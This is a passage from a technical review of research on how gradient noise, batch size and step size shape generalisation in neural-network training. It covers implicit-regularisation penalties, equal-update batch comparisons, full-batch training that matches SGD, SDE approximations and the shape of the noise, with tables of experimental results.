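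The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it does not move the global minima of the training loss. Barrett and Dherin point out that it also does not help the weights escape from a local minimum. It matters when many equally good minima lie side by side, as they do in large networks, because a small change of path then leads to a different minimum.

Their simplest example is a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, so only the product ab affects the output. If the right product is 1, then a = b = 1 is a minimum with a curvature of 2 (for an input of 1), and a = 4, b = ¼ is another with a curvature of about 16. The penalty is proportional to a² + b² times the loss, which steers the weights towards the flatter minimum, where they are equal. Training runs with larger steps ended closer to it. But all these minima make the same predictions, so the example can't show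 that larger steps improve accuracy.

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST with step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. Larger steps led to gentler slopes and higher test accuracy. They compared each network at its best test accuracy, so that slow learning at small step sizes would not distort the result, and they found the same pattern in full-batch runs. To separate the penalty from everything else a large step does, they also added it to the loss explicitly, which allows it to be strong while the steps stay small. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%.

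The formula has held up mathematically. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extended the method to Adam and a related algorithm, RMSProp. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) checks a measurement method against Barrett and Dherin's penalty as a known answer, but does not retest their claims about generalisation.

### What random batches add to the penalty

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, carried out the calculation for SGD. The first author is the Samuel Smith who had derived the noise scale with Le, and the new result led him to a different explanation. When the batch is a small part of the training set, the average path of SGD over an epoch follows the modified loss

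L + (η/4) × ‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) × Γ

Γ is the average squared distance between the gradient of a single example and the mean gradient. The first penalty, which Barrett and Dherin found, depends on η alone. The second depends on η/B and disappears for the full batch. The second penalty favours weights at which the training examples have similar gradients.

In the earlier example, where a weight's single-example gradients have mean 2 and variance 5 and η = 0.1, the first penalty is 0.1 at any batch size. The second is 0.125 for B = 1, 0.031 for B = 4 and about 0.001 for B = 100. In a real network, single-example gradients usually vary far more relative to their mean, so the second penalty dominates up to much larger batches. When it dominates, keeping η/B constant keeps the regularisation constant, which gives the linear scaling rule. At very large batch sizes only the first penalty matters, and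 Smith, Dherin and colleagues expect the best step size to stop depending on B.

This derivation assumes, as in most practical training, that each epoch uses every example exactly once. If the steps are small, the updates of one epoch then add up to nearly the same total in any order, and the errors of different batches cancel. At the next order in η, the average remaining effect is a consistent bias described by the two penalties. Differences between batches still matter a great deal, but the derivation treats their effect as this bias rather than as random kicks.

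To test this, the researchers trained a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. Test accuracy was best at a step size of 1/64, which was 16 times as large as the best step size for training accuracy. They then kept the step size at 1/512 and added the penalty explicitly. Test accuracy rose, and the best penalty strength was again 1/64, the value the theory predicts. With that penalty in place, the same step size was best for both training and test accuracy. So in this network, the penalty seems to account for most of the larger step's benefit to test accuracy.

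A further experiment weakens the penalty while keeping the temperature η/B fixed. Instead of one update per batch, the program makes n smaller updates on the same batch before drawing the next, with step sizes that add up to η. The SDE therefore predicts the same outcome for every n, but the penalty is n times weaker. With a larger Wide ResNet and batches of 32, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16. With n = 16, the program made 16 times as many updates over the same 400 epochs, which is evidence against undertraining as the cause. The experiment does not show that noise is unnecessary, since every run used small batches.

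The theory assumes that ηN/B, the sum of the step sizes over an epoch, is small, which is a serious limitation that its authors acknowledge. For the best run in the first experiment it is about 24, so later terms in the approximation could be important, and the good agreement with experiment is partly unexplained. The calculation also fails near the stability limit, where the weights oscillate, so it can't describe the edge of stability.

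### The order in which a network learns

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, start from a familiar observation: a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01 was ahead of one trained at 0.1 for the first 60 epochs, on both the training images and new ones, but fell behind once both step sizes were cut. The advantage of the network trained at 0.1 appeared only after the cut, so something about the early phase must have mattered.

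They argue that the step size changes what a network learns first. They constructed a dataset with two kinds of pattern. The first is simple, since a straight boundary separates the classes, but it is so noisy that a network needs many examples to learn it. The second needs a more complicated boundary, but it varies so little that a network can memorise it from a few examples. A fifth of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, a fifth contain only the memorisable one, and the rest contain both.

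With small steps, a two-layer network quickly memorises the second pattern. It then classifies the examples containing both patterns correctly, so they produce almost no gradient for learning the noisy pattern, leaving only a fifth of the data to learn it from. With large steps, the network can't maintain the precise weights that memorising requires. It first learns the noisy pattern from four fifths of the data, then memorises the second pattern after the step size falls. Li and colleagues proved that starting with large steps and then reducing them gives a lower test error on this dataset.

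They imitated the dataset by adding a patch of 7 × 7 pixels to most CIFAR-10 images. The patch indicated the class, and 16% of the images contained only the patch. A network trained with small steps learned the patch almost at once and reached about 70% accuracy on images without it, compared with about 83% after small-step training on unmodified CIFAR-10. With large initial steps, the network did not use the patch until the step size dropped.

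However, this result depends partly on noise. The proof adds Gaussian noise to every update, and a larger step magnifies it. This noise stops the network from memorising the second pattern early. In the patch experiment, small steps combined with noise inside the network also delayed learning of the patch, and on ordinary CIFAR-10 images the added noise raised the accuracy of small-step training by 4.72%. If noise can replace the large step, the result is stronger evidence that early training matters than that large steps help by themselves.

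### Predictions for full-batch training

Full-batch descent has no gradient noise, so it is the natural way to test whether large steps help by themselves. If they do, test accuracy should rise with the step size, even among runs that fit the training set equally well, until training becomes too unstable to finish. Some evidence supports this. In 2020 work cited by Smith, Dherin and colleagues, Lewkowycz and colleagues trained wide networks with full-batch descent on a squared-error loss and got the best test accuracy at step sizes close to those at which training diverges. The loss in these runs could rise at first, as the weights moved from a region too sharp for the step size to a flatter one.

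Full-batch training has matched SGD in some later experiments. If the stability limit fully explains the benefit of large steps, a large enough step should be sufficient for this match. But the step can't grow in proportion to the batch. On CIFAR-10, the linear rule would turn a step size of 0.1 at a batch size of 128 into about 39 for the full batch of 50,000. A step of 39 is stable only where the sharpness is below 0.05, and the VGG network of Cohen and colleagues had a sharpness of 6.3 at the start of training.

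The penalty theory predicts that full-batch training will usually fall short of SGD, even at its best step size, because it lacks the penalty term that depends on η/B. Adding that term to the loss should bring its test accuracy up to that of SGD. Li and colleagues' account gives less reason to expect a benefit from large full-batch steps, since in their proof noise keeps the network from memorising too early.

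## Whether noise helps when every batch size is tuned

Early comparisons gave large batches too few updates and badly chosen step sizes, which could make them look worse than they are. A fair test therefore gives every batch size the same number of updates and tunes the step size for each. If a large batch then reaches a lower training loss than a small one but still has lower test accuracy, undertraining can't be the reason.

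Smith, Elsen and De ran this test in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They first worked out the batch sizes at which noise should visibly help.

### Noise-dominated and curvature-dominated training

With small batches, training is noise-dominated. Gradient noise keeps the best step size well below the stability limit of 2/λ. The temperature η/B then governs training, so the linear scaling rule holds. With large batches, training is curvature-dominated. The noise is weak, and the best step size stays just below the stability limit as the batch size grows.

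Suppose that test accuracy is highest at a temperature (step size divided by batch size) of 0.001 and that training is unstable at step sizes above 2. A batch of 500 then needs a step size of 0.5, and a batch of 1,000 needs 1. A batch of 8,000 would need 8 but is limited to 2, so its temperature is at most a quarter of the best value. Comparing batches of 500 and 1,000 would show no difference in accuracy even if noise were essential, because tuning the step size restores the noise lost by using the larger batch. The benefit of noise should become visible only with batches above 2,000, which need a step size beyond the stability limit.

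To check that both regimes exist, the researchers trained a network for 200 epochs at many batch sizes. Without momentum, the best step size grew in proportion to the batch size up to about 512 and then stayed constant. Test accuracy was level up to the same point and then fell. Momentum made no difference below 512 but helped above it. In steep directions the gradient often changes sign between updates, so momentum's running total of gradients partly cancels, which allows larger steps. The change from one regime to the other was often very sharp, which surprised the researchers.

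The batch size at which training stops being noise-dominated depends on the network. In a network without batch normalisation, accuracy began to fall at a batch size of about 8 with plain SGD and about 256 with momentum. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training with momentum was still noise-dominated at a batch size of 4,096. For an LSTM trained on text, the best step size grew as the square root of the batch size rather than linearly. Smith, Elsen and De suggest that this is because the linear rule requires independent batches, and consecutive batches of text are not independent.

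Sclocchi and Wyart derive a related boundary for their perceptron. Their loss requires each example to lie on the correct side by a set margin, and noise stops mattering once the temperature falls to about the size of that margin.

### The test with equal updates

The main experiment trained a 16-4 Wide-ResNet (16 layers, four times the usual width) on CIFAR-10. Every run made 9,765 updates with momentum, though the paper's introduction gives 9,725. The step size stayed constant for the first half of training, then was halved after every further twentieth of the run. Batch normalisation used ghost batches of 64. For each step size on a grid, Smith, Elsen and De trained the network 15 times and averaged the best 12 runs. They picked the best step size by test accuracy, which makes all the reported accuracies slightly optimistic.

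In the table of results, the step size is η/(1 − m), and the temperature is the step size divided by the batch size. The passes and temperatures are calculated from the settings.

| Batch size | Passes over the data | Test accuracy | Final training loss | Best step size | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 | 4 | 0.0156 |
| 512 | 100 | 94.2% | 0.171 | 4 | 0.0078 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 94.5% | 0.107 | 8 | 0.0078 |
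| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 | 8 | 0.0039 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 94.7% | 0.025 | 16 | 0.0039 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 | 32 | 0.0020 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 | 32 | 0.0010 |

Test accuracy rose with batch size up to 2,048, as the undertraining view predicts. From 2,048 to 16,384, training loss fell by two thirds, but test accuracy fell by 2.4 points. At 32,768, training loss was still lower than at 2,048 and test accuracy was five points lower, so a shortage of updates can't explain the drop in accuracy.

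When every batch size gets the same number of updates, larger batches repeat each image more often, which alone can cause overfitting. The network saw each image about 3,200 times at a batch size of 16,384, compared with 400 times at 2,048. Smith, Elsen and De therefore tried shorter runs at 16,384, but none gave higher test accuracy. The same network also kept its accuracy when they trained it for up to 6,400 epochs with batches of 64. Repetition therefore probably did not lower this network's test accuracy.

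The temperatures fit the noise explanation less well. The batch of 8,192 had the lowest temperature in the table, an eighth of that at 2,048, yet it lost only 0.3 points. If temperature alone determined test accuracy, the batch of 16,384 should have done better than the batch of 8,192, because its temperature was four times as high, but it did worse. Results at the two largest batch sizes also varied more between runs, and the training loss had started to rise again, so very large steps may have disrupted training. The experiment is good evidence that something other than undertraining lowers test accuracy at very large batch sizes. Noise is the leading candidate, but the experiment does not isolate it completely.

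The search also covered only the step size, with the momentum coefficient fixed at 0.9 and the L2 penalty at 0.0005 for every batch size. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* found that large batches were more sensitive than small ones to all of Adam's settings, including the two coefficients that control its running averages. If the same is true of SGD with momentum, tuning the step size alone still puts large batches at a disadvantage.

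### Other networks and the exceptions

Smith, Elsen and De repeated the test with five other combinations of network and data. The next table compares the batch size that gave the best test result with the largest batch size that reached a lower training loss, so undertraining can't explain a worse test result from the larger batch. The LSTM's score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the next word as hard to predict. The autoencoder learns to reproduce images after compressing them, and its score is the mean squared error. Lower is better for both scores.

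| Network and data | Best batch | Test result | Passes | Larger batch | Test result | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-4 Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 94.9% | 400 | 32,768 | 89.9% | 6,400 |
| The same, no batch normalisation | 128 | 94.6% | 400 | 2,048 | 93.0% | 6,400 |
| 28-10 Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2,048 | 80.2% | 400 | 8,192 | 78.1% | 1,600 |
| The same, no batch normalisation | 128 | 79.4% | 400 | 1,024 | 76.0% | 3,200 |
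| LSTM, Penn Treebank text | 64 | 81.67 | 40 | 256 | 92.19 | 160 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 64 | 2.91 | 200 | 1,024 | 2.96 | 3,200 |

The larger batch did worse in every row, but for some of these networks it is harder to rule out repeated passes over the training data as the cause. With batches of 64, the CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation began to lose test accuracy when trained for more than 400 epochs. In the equal-update test, its best batch size was the one that allowed exactly 400 epochs. The LSTM's perplexity with batches of 64 started to rise after 56 epochs, and the larger batch in this test went through the text 160 times. In both cases, training for fewer updates might have recovered some of the lost performance.

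For the autoencoder, the larger batch raised the error by less than 2%. Smith, Elsen and De accept that noise mattered much less here and think stopping training early matters more for this network.

### The best step size in longer training

A further experiment kept the batch size at 64 and varied the length of training from 50 to 6,400 epochs, a 128-fold range. Convergence theory predicts that longer training calls for smaller steps, and the best step size for training loss did fall 16-fold. The best step size for test accuracy fell only twofold with batch normalisation and not at all without it. Large steps therefore still gave better test accuracy when there was plenty of time to train with small ones.

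The schedule might have caused this, because it always set the final step size to a fixed fraction of the initial one. They therefore tuned the two step sizes separately. Beyond 400 epochs, the best initial step size for test accuracy no longer changed, while the best final step size kept falling. The best step sizes for test accuracy started higher and ended lower than those that minimised training loss.

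Smith, Elsen and De conclude that there is an optimal temperature early in training that doesn't depend on how long training lasts. But when the batch size is fixed, temperature rises and falls with step size, so the result equally supports the view that large steps help by themselves.

The LSTM behaved similarly, but the autoencoder did the opposite. Its best step size for test error fell as training grew longer, while its best step size for training error stayed the same. At the larger step size, the autoencoder had already overfitted by the time the schedule first reduced the step size.

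### Full-batch training that matches SGD

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried to match SGD without gradient noise. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 images for every update. For batch normalisation, they divided the images into fixed blocks of 128 so that it added no randomness. The table starts with full-batch training using SGD's settings, and each later row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

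| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings as SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, peak step size of 0.4 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Peak step size doubled to 0.8 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty on blocks of 32 instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

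Gradient clipping shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, here 0.25, and leaves its direction unchanged. It acts like a smaller step size where the loss is steep. Full-batch training at these step sizes runs close to the edge of stability, and clipping reduces the damage from jumps in the loss. It also brought the final training loss down to about 0.0017, the level SGD reached.

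The gradient penalty makes explicit a penalty that, in theory, SGD applies implicitly. It is a quarter of the step size times the squared length of each fixed block's gradient, averaged over the blocks. The penalty is small only if the loss is nearly flat for each block of images separately, not just for the whole training set.

Every part of the final recipe seems to matter. Its accuracy was 91.08% without clipping and 86.28% with only 300 updates. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD raised accuracy by only 0.11 points, less than the variation between runs, as expected if small batches already provide most of the penalty's benefit.

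The only remaining randomness came from altering the images during each pass. To remove it, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained on this fixed set. Full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy on it in a single run, compared with 95.20% for SGD. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default step size and 90.07% with double that step size.

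The recipe also matched or exceeded SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 without further tuning. On VGG-16, it came within about half a point of SGD with a higher clipping limit.

The recipe's main drawback is that it takes about 20 times as much gradient computation as SGD. Full-batch training made ten times as many passes over the data, and the penalty doubles the number of gradients to compute. Each experiment took 16 to 32 GPU-hours, and about ten times that on the enlarged dataset. The final settings needed little searching. The clipping limit came from earlier papers and the penalty's strength from the theory, and peak step sizes from 0.4 to 1.6 all gave about 95% accuracy. Choosing which techniques to include took more effort. Label smoothing, for example, helped Shallue and colleagues with large batches on ImageNet but brought no clear gain here.

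### Useful but not necessary

Smith, Elsen and De found that accuracy falls if noise becomes very weak while the rest of the training method, apart from the step size, stays the same. Geiping and colleagues found that a different method can reach the same accuracy without noise. Both results can hold if noise is useful but replaceable.

The full-batch experiments include a version of the other paper's result. With clipping but no penalty, full-batch training fitted the training images as well as SGD did, but its accuracy on new images was 1.85 points lower. Doubling the step size at that stage lowered accuracy slightly, to 93.75%. Neither undertraining nor too small a step explains the remaining gap. Adding the penalty, which imitates the average effect of noise, closed most of it.

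However, the penalty does not copy that effect exactly. The part of the penalty due to noise is proportional to η/B, so with blocks of 32 and a peak step size of 0.8, it is 32 times as strong as in the SGD run with batches of 128. Geiping and colleagues also note that the theory assumes smaller steps than they used. Their experiment shows that full-batch training can match SGD on CIFAR-10, but not that the theory describes SGD accurately.

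In *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (2022), Novack, Kaur and colleagues tested the penalty on four image datasets. They compared batch sizes of 128 and 5,120 on ResNet-18, tuning the step size separately for each method. They also tried a variant of the penalty that uses labels sampled from the network's predictions instead of the true labels.

| Data | Batch of 128 | Batch of 5,120 | 5,120 with penalty | 5,120 with variant |
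|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.33% | 90.00% | 91.98% | 91.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.01% | 66.45% | 70.22% | 71.19% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.64% | 27.71% | 37.78% | 40.25% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.69% | 90.37% | 92.77% | 93.72% |

The table shows a gap on all four datasets despite the tuning, and the two penalties, which used blocks of 128 images, closed most or all of it. With blocks of 2,560, half the batch, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 64.23% and 65.44%, below that of the large batch without a penalty. The larger blocks did not fail completely, since they still reached 37.71% on Tiny-ImageNet. A block that large averages out most of the differences between images. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from penalising differences between small groups of examples, an effect that gradient noise, rather than a large step alone, would normally supply.

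Results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to harder datasets. When Novack and colleagues gave every large-batch update the same length, with no penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 92.10%, almost the small-batch level. On CIFAR-100 the same method reached only 66.83%, far below the 71.21% of small batches in that comparison. Geiping and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images in all their full-batch runs, so whether their complete recipe works on harder data is an open question.

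### Related experiments from 2025 and 2026

Several recent experiments address the question, but none repeats the test of Smith, Elsen and De on a standard image network. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) is closest in design. It trained a small network for a million updates at every batch size on a logic task with 256 training examples. Noise brought no benefit, as the full batch reached a median test accuracy of 74.32% and batches of 16 to 128 reached between 73.85% and 74.34%. This result shows that noise does not always help, but it does little to challenge the image results, because the network used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and the task is far smaller than CIFAR-10.

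*Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) compared batch sizes for fine-tuning language models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Each run had 200 updates. Larger batches did better, with diminishing returns. Even with a batch size of 512, training made only about one pass through the data, so in these runs larger batches mainly let the model train on more new examples. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the classic results in favour of small batches come from many passes over a fixed dataset.

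*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) found that smaller batches and larger steps both improved the images from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, at the best point in training. These models eventually start to memorise their training images. The number of updates before memorisation began was inversely proportional to the batch size, so it began after about the same number of passes through the data at every batch size. This adds to the concern that comparing batch sizes after the same number of updates exposes large batches to more overfitting.

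Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, offer a reason why noise should help on new data. Where the gradient varies a lot between batches, the solution would probably also change a lot with a different training set. By avoiding such places, SGD favours solutions that depend less on which examples are in the training set. They tested this on two-dimensional functions with a false minimum that existed only because of the sample drawn. All methods used the same step size and number of updates. SGD usually avoided the false minimum, even when it was deeper and wider than the true one, and had a much lower average test loss than full-batch descent.

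## Whether the shape of the noise matters as well as its size

Gradient noise of a given size can differ in how often it takes extreme values and in which directions it moves the weights, and both can change during training. The single-ratio view leaves out these differences because it describes the noise by one number, either the temperature η/B or the noise scale g. That number comes from an SDE, which may not describe SGD accurately at the step sizes people use.

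### Simulating the SDE

The SDE replaces SGD's separate steps with continuous movement, and its actual noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. Earlier proofs that the two stay close require unrealistically small step sizes. Simulating the SDE directly would require computing the full-batch gradient and the noise covariance at each of many tiny steps. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) introduces a method that needs less computation, called stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG).

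SVAG replaces each SGD update with l smaller ones of step size η/l. Every small update draws two independent batches and adds their gradients with the coefficients

(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2

The coefficients add up to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares add up to l, so the variance is l times as large. For l = 5, the coefficients are 2 and −1. In the earlier one-weight example, single-example gradients have mean 2 and variance 5, and η = 0.1. A small update then has a step size of 0.02, a mean of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.02 × √25 = 0.1. If the gradient stays the same across the updates, five small updates move the weight by −0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.224, the same mean and standard deviation as one SGD update.

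As l grows, the steps become smaller and their combined noise approaches a bell curve, so SVAG approaches the SDE. Li and colleagues proved that the difference between them shrinks in proportion to 1/l if the loss is smooth enough. If increasing l doesn't change the training curve, the SDE describes that run well.

They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with values of l from 1 to 32. With η = 0.8 and B = 128, the accuracy curves nearly coincided. With η = 6.4 and B = 1,024, which gives the same temperature, the curves for larger l converged to a different curve from SGD's. As the step size and batch size grow together, SGD eventually loses accuracy while the SDE does not. The loss therefore comes from taking large separate steps, not from a change in the noise that the SDE describes.

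These results seem to conflict with the experiment in which Smith, Dherin and colleagues lowered test accuracy by making several smaller updates on each batch at an unchanged temperature. Their penalty theory may explain the difference. The smaller updates also weakened the penalty on differences between the examples' gradients. SVAG keeps that penalty at the same strength, because it divides the step size by l but multiplies the noise variance by l, and it weakens only the penalty on the full-batch gradient.

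### Predicting where linear scaling fails

Li and colleagues also derived a condition that the SDE must meet in networks with normalisation layers. Multiplying the weights of such a network by a constant does not change its output, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weight vector. Each gradient step therefore lengthens the weight vector, while weight decay shortens it, and at a constant step size the two effects eventually balance.

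Here, "signal" means the squared length of the full-batch gradient, and "noise" means the total variance of the gradient noise. One SGD update adds η² × (signal + noise) to the squared length of the weight vector. Over the same time, the SDE adds η² × noise, because smooth movement at right angles to the vector does not lengthen it. If the signal is as large as the noise, SGD lengthens the weight vector twice as fast as the SDE does.

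Li and colleagues compared three quantities once training had reached this balance: the squared length of the weights, the signal and the noise. They proved that SGD and the SDE can agree to within a factor of √2 on all three only if the noise is at least as large as the signal.

A similar argument limits the linear scaling rule. If R is the ratio of noise to signal at batch size B, then multiplying both the batch size and the step size by k must change at least one of these quantities by more than a factor of √2 once

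k > 2(1 + R)

For example, if R were 3 at a batch size of 128, the rule would fail above 1,024. An engineer can estimate R from a single small-batch run. In tests on residual networks and VGG-19, the predicted limit was close to the batch size at which test error rose more than 20% above its lowest value.

The linear rule can work even where the SDE fails. Li and colleagues constructed an example in which the rule holds at every step size and batch size, although the noise is never close to a bell curve and SGD never behaves like the SDE. The rule's success in experiments such as Goyal and colleagues' on ImageNet is therefore weaker evidence for the SDE than it seems.

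In some models, an SDE remains accurate at large step sizes. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model that multiplies each input by the product of two weights. As the number of inputs d grows, the differences between SGD and the SDE in the loss and the trace of the Hessian shrink almost as fast as 1/√d. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, the SDE was accurate even at step sizes where training diverged. However, every update in this model uses a new random example, so there is no fixed training set to overfit.

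### Heavy tails

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) argued in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* that gradient noise is often many standard deviations from its mean, which almost never happens with bell-curve noise. In the heavy-tailed distributions they consider, the probability of a large value x falls only as 1/|x|^(α+1). The tail index α lies between 0 and 2, where 2 gives a bell curve and smaller values make extremes more common. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, so averaging over a larger batch does not produce a bell curve.

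Heavy-tailed noise would change how the weights leave a basin. Bell-curve noise moves them up the wall in many small steps, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the wall's height. Heavy-tailed noise can move them out in one jump, so the time depends on the basin's width rather than the wall's height. In a one-weight example with two basins, the time spent in each is proportional to its width to the power α. With α = 1.1, the weight spends about 2.1 times as long in a basin that is twice as wide. SGD would then spend more time in wide minima even if the noise were unrelated to curvature.

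Şimşekli and colleagues estimated α at 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, and at 1.0 to 1.1 for convolutional networks wide enough to perform reasonably well. The batch size made little difference. But their estimator pools the noise of all the weights into one list and assumes the noise is equally strong for every weight. Suppose 100 weights all have bell-curve noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99 of them and 100 for the other. The pooled list has a standard deviation of about 10, and about one entry in 160 is more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with less than one in a million for a bell curve. Li and colleagues proved that the estimator can classify bell-curve noise as heavy-tailed.

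Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, tested the two kinds of variation separately. They froze the 62,006 weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network, and computed gradients on many batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images. Before training, the gradients of the different weights within one batch passed a test for power-law tails in 81.8% of batches. When they instead examined each weight's gradients across batches, which isolates the noise from random sampling, no weight passed the power-law test and 66.8% passed a test for a bell curve.

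The noise still doesn't follow a bell curve exactly. If it did, about 95% of the weights would pass the normality test, but the pass rate stayed well below that even with batches of 1,000. However, the heavy tails that Şimşekli and colleagues measured seem to come mostly from differences between weights.

The shape of the tails also seems to matter little for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues compared SGD at a batch size of 125 with full-batch descent plus bell-curve noise of the same covariance. SGD reached a test accuracy of 89.4% and the bell-curve version 89.3%, while full-batch descent without noise reached 75.5%. All three used the same step size, so 75.5% is probably not the best full-batch training could achieve. The close match between SGD and the bell-curve version is good evidence that the noise's effect on accuracy depends mainly on its covariance, at least for this network.

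### Noise along sharp and flat directions

The noise covariance describes both the total size of the noise and its directions. To see why direction matters, consider the loss L = 50x² + ½y², with curvature 100 along x and 1 along y. With a step size of η = 0.01, descent without noise is stable. Suppose the gradient noise at each update has a total variance of 300 times the current loss. Noise of variance v along a direction of curvature λ raises the expected loss by ½λη²v per update.

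If all the noise lies along x, it adds ½ × 100 × 0.0001 × 300L = 1.5L to the loss. The loss then grows by at least half at every update, and the weights move away from the minimum. If all the noise lies along y, it adds only 0.015L. The gradient step removes about 2% of the loss along y and all of the loss along x, so the total loss falls and the weights converge.

Noise that shrinks with the loss is realistic for a network that can fit all its training examples. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for one example is the network's error on it times the slope of the output with respect to the weights, so the noise disappears as the errors do. Noise with a fixed limit could raise the expected loss by at most a constant amount per update, but when the noise grows with the loss, each rise makes the next one larger. This feedback explains why the weights in the escape experiment of *The alignment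 property of SGD noise* left a sharp minimum within ten steps.

That paper's authors, Wu, Wang and Su, turned the argument into a limit on sharpness. They define a factor μ that measures how strongly the noise points along the sharp directions, relative to the current loss. It equals 1 if the noise covariance for single examples is 2L times the Hessian. They measure sharpness by the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, ‖H‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. Each update multiplies the expected loss by at least μη²‖H‖²/B. The minimum can be stable only if this number is at most 1, which gives

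‖H‖ ≤ √(B/μ)/η

With η = 0.01 and μ = 1, the limit on the Frobenius norm is 100 for a batch size of 1 and 1,000 for a batch size of 100. Full-batch descent at this step size only requires each curvature to stay below 200, so a minimum with 10,000 directions of curvature 199 would be stable even though its Frobenius norm is 19,900. Aligned noise therefore limits how many sharp directions a minimum can have, as well as how sharp each one is.

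If noise of the same total variance were spread evenly over all p weights, the corresponding limit on the trace of the Hessian would be √(pB)/η. This limit loosens as the network grows, because most of the noise then moves the weights along flat directions, where the loss hardly changes.

The formula is also a problem for the single-ratio view, because it depends on √B/η rather than B/η. Multiplying both B and η by four leaves the temperature the same but halves the limit on sharpness. Only the square-root rule would keep the limit constant. However, the formula gives an upper bound, and the actual sharpness may be well below it. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the measured norm came close to the bound, though less so at larger batch sizes, where the derivation leaves out more of what makes training unstable.

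Real noise may not follow curvature as closely as the escape-time theory of Xie, Sato and Sugiyama assumes. Xie and colleagues later pointed out that the evidence that the noise covariance matches the Hessian covered only the small eigenvalues. When they computed the largest ones, the two matrices sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, even near a minimum.

Wu, Wang and Su's limit requires only partial alignment, which they found in every network they tested, including VGG-19 and ResNet-110. They leave open whether a smaller Frobenius norm leads to better test accuracy.

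### Noise that changes with the weights

Gradient noise can also favour solutions where it is weaker, whatever their curvature. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of adding noise to large-batch training of VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. Gaussian noise that was equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights improved validation results by only about 2%, even at its best strength. Label noise, which randomly changes the training labels at each update, improved them by about 15% and recovered the small-batch result. Similarly, Shallue and colleagues improved large-batch training with label smoothing but not with Gaussian noise.

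HaoChen and colleagues explain the difference with a model that has inputs xᵢ and weights vᵢ and outputs the sum of vᵢ²xᵢ. The model has far more weights than training examples, but only r weights are nonzero in the correct solution. Label noise of ±δ changes weight i by ±ηδxᵢvᵢ, so its effect on each weight is proportional to that weight.

Suppose the noise multiplies a weight by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average stays the same, but one change of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.99, so after 100 updates a typical weight has shrunk to about 60% of its starting value. The noise disappears as the weight approaches zero, so the weight tends to stay there, while the gradient keeps restoring the weights needed to fit the data. Gaussian noise is as strong at zero as anywhere else, so it keeps pushing unneeded weights away from zero.

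HaoChen and colleagues proved that SGD with strong enough label noise and a suitable step-size schedule comes arbitrarily close to the correct solution, even from very large initial weights. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as r², which can be far smaller than the number of weights. With Gaussian noise, the weights never settle into a stable distribution if the number of examples is at most a third of the number of weights, even when every weight in the correct solution is zero.

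Once the model fits every example exactly, the noise from random batches vanishes, but label noise continues. HaoChen and colleagues chose label noise partly because this persistence makes it easier to analyse. In their experiments on the small model, batch noise also led to better solutions than Gaussian noise did.

Lan and colleagues made a similar comparison in the two-dimensional experiment where SGD usually avoided a false minimum. They built each training loss by averaging 30 functions drawn at random, with replacement, from a population of 30. The average test loss was 5.33 for SGD, about 11 for full-batch descent with added Gaussian noise, and about 14 for full-batch descent without it. SGD spent most of its time where the sampled functions had similar gradients. Gaussian noise does not depend on the sample, so it can't steer the weights towards such places.

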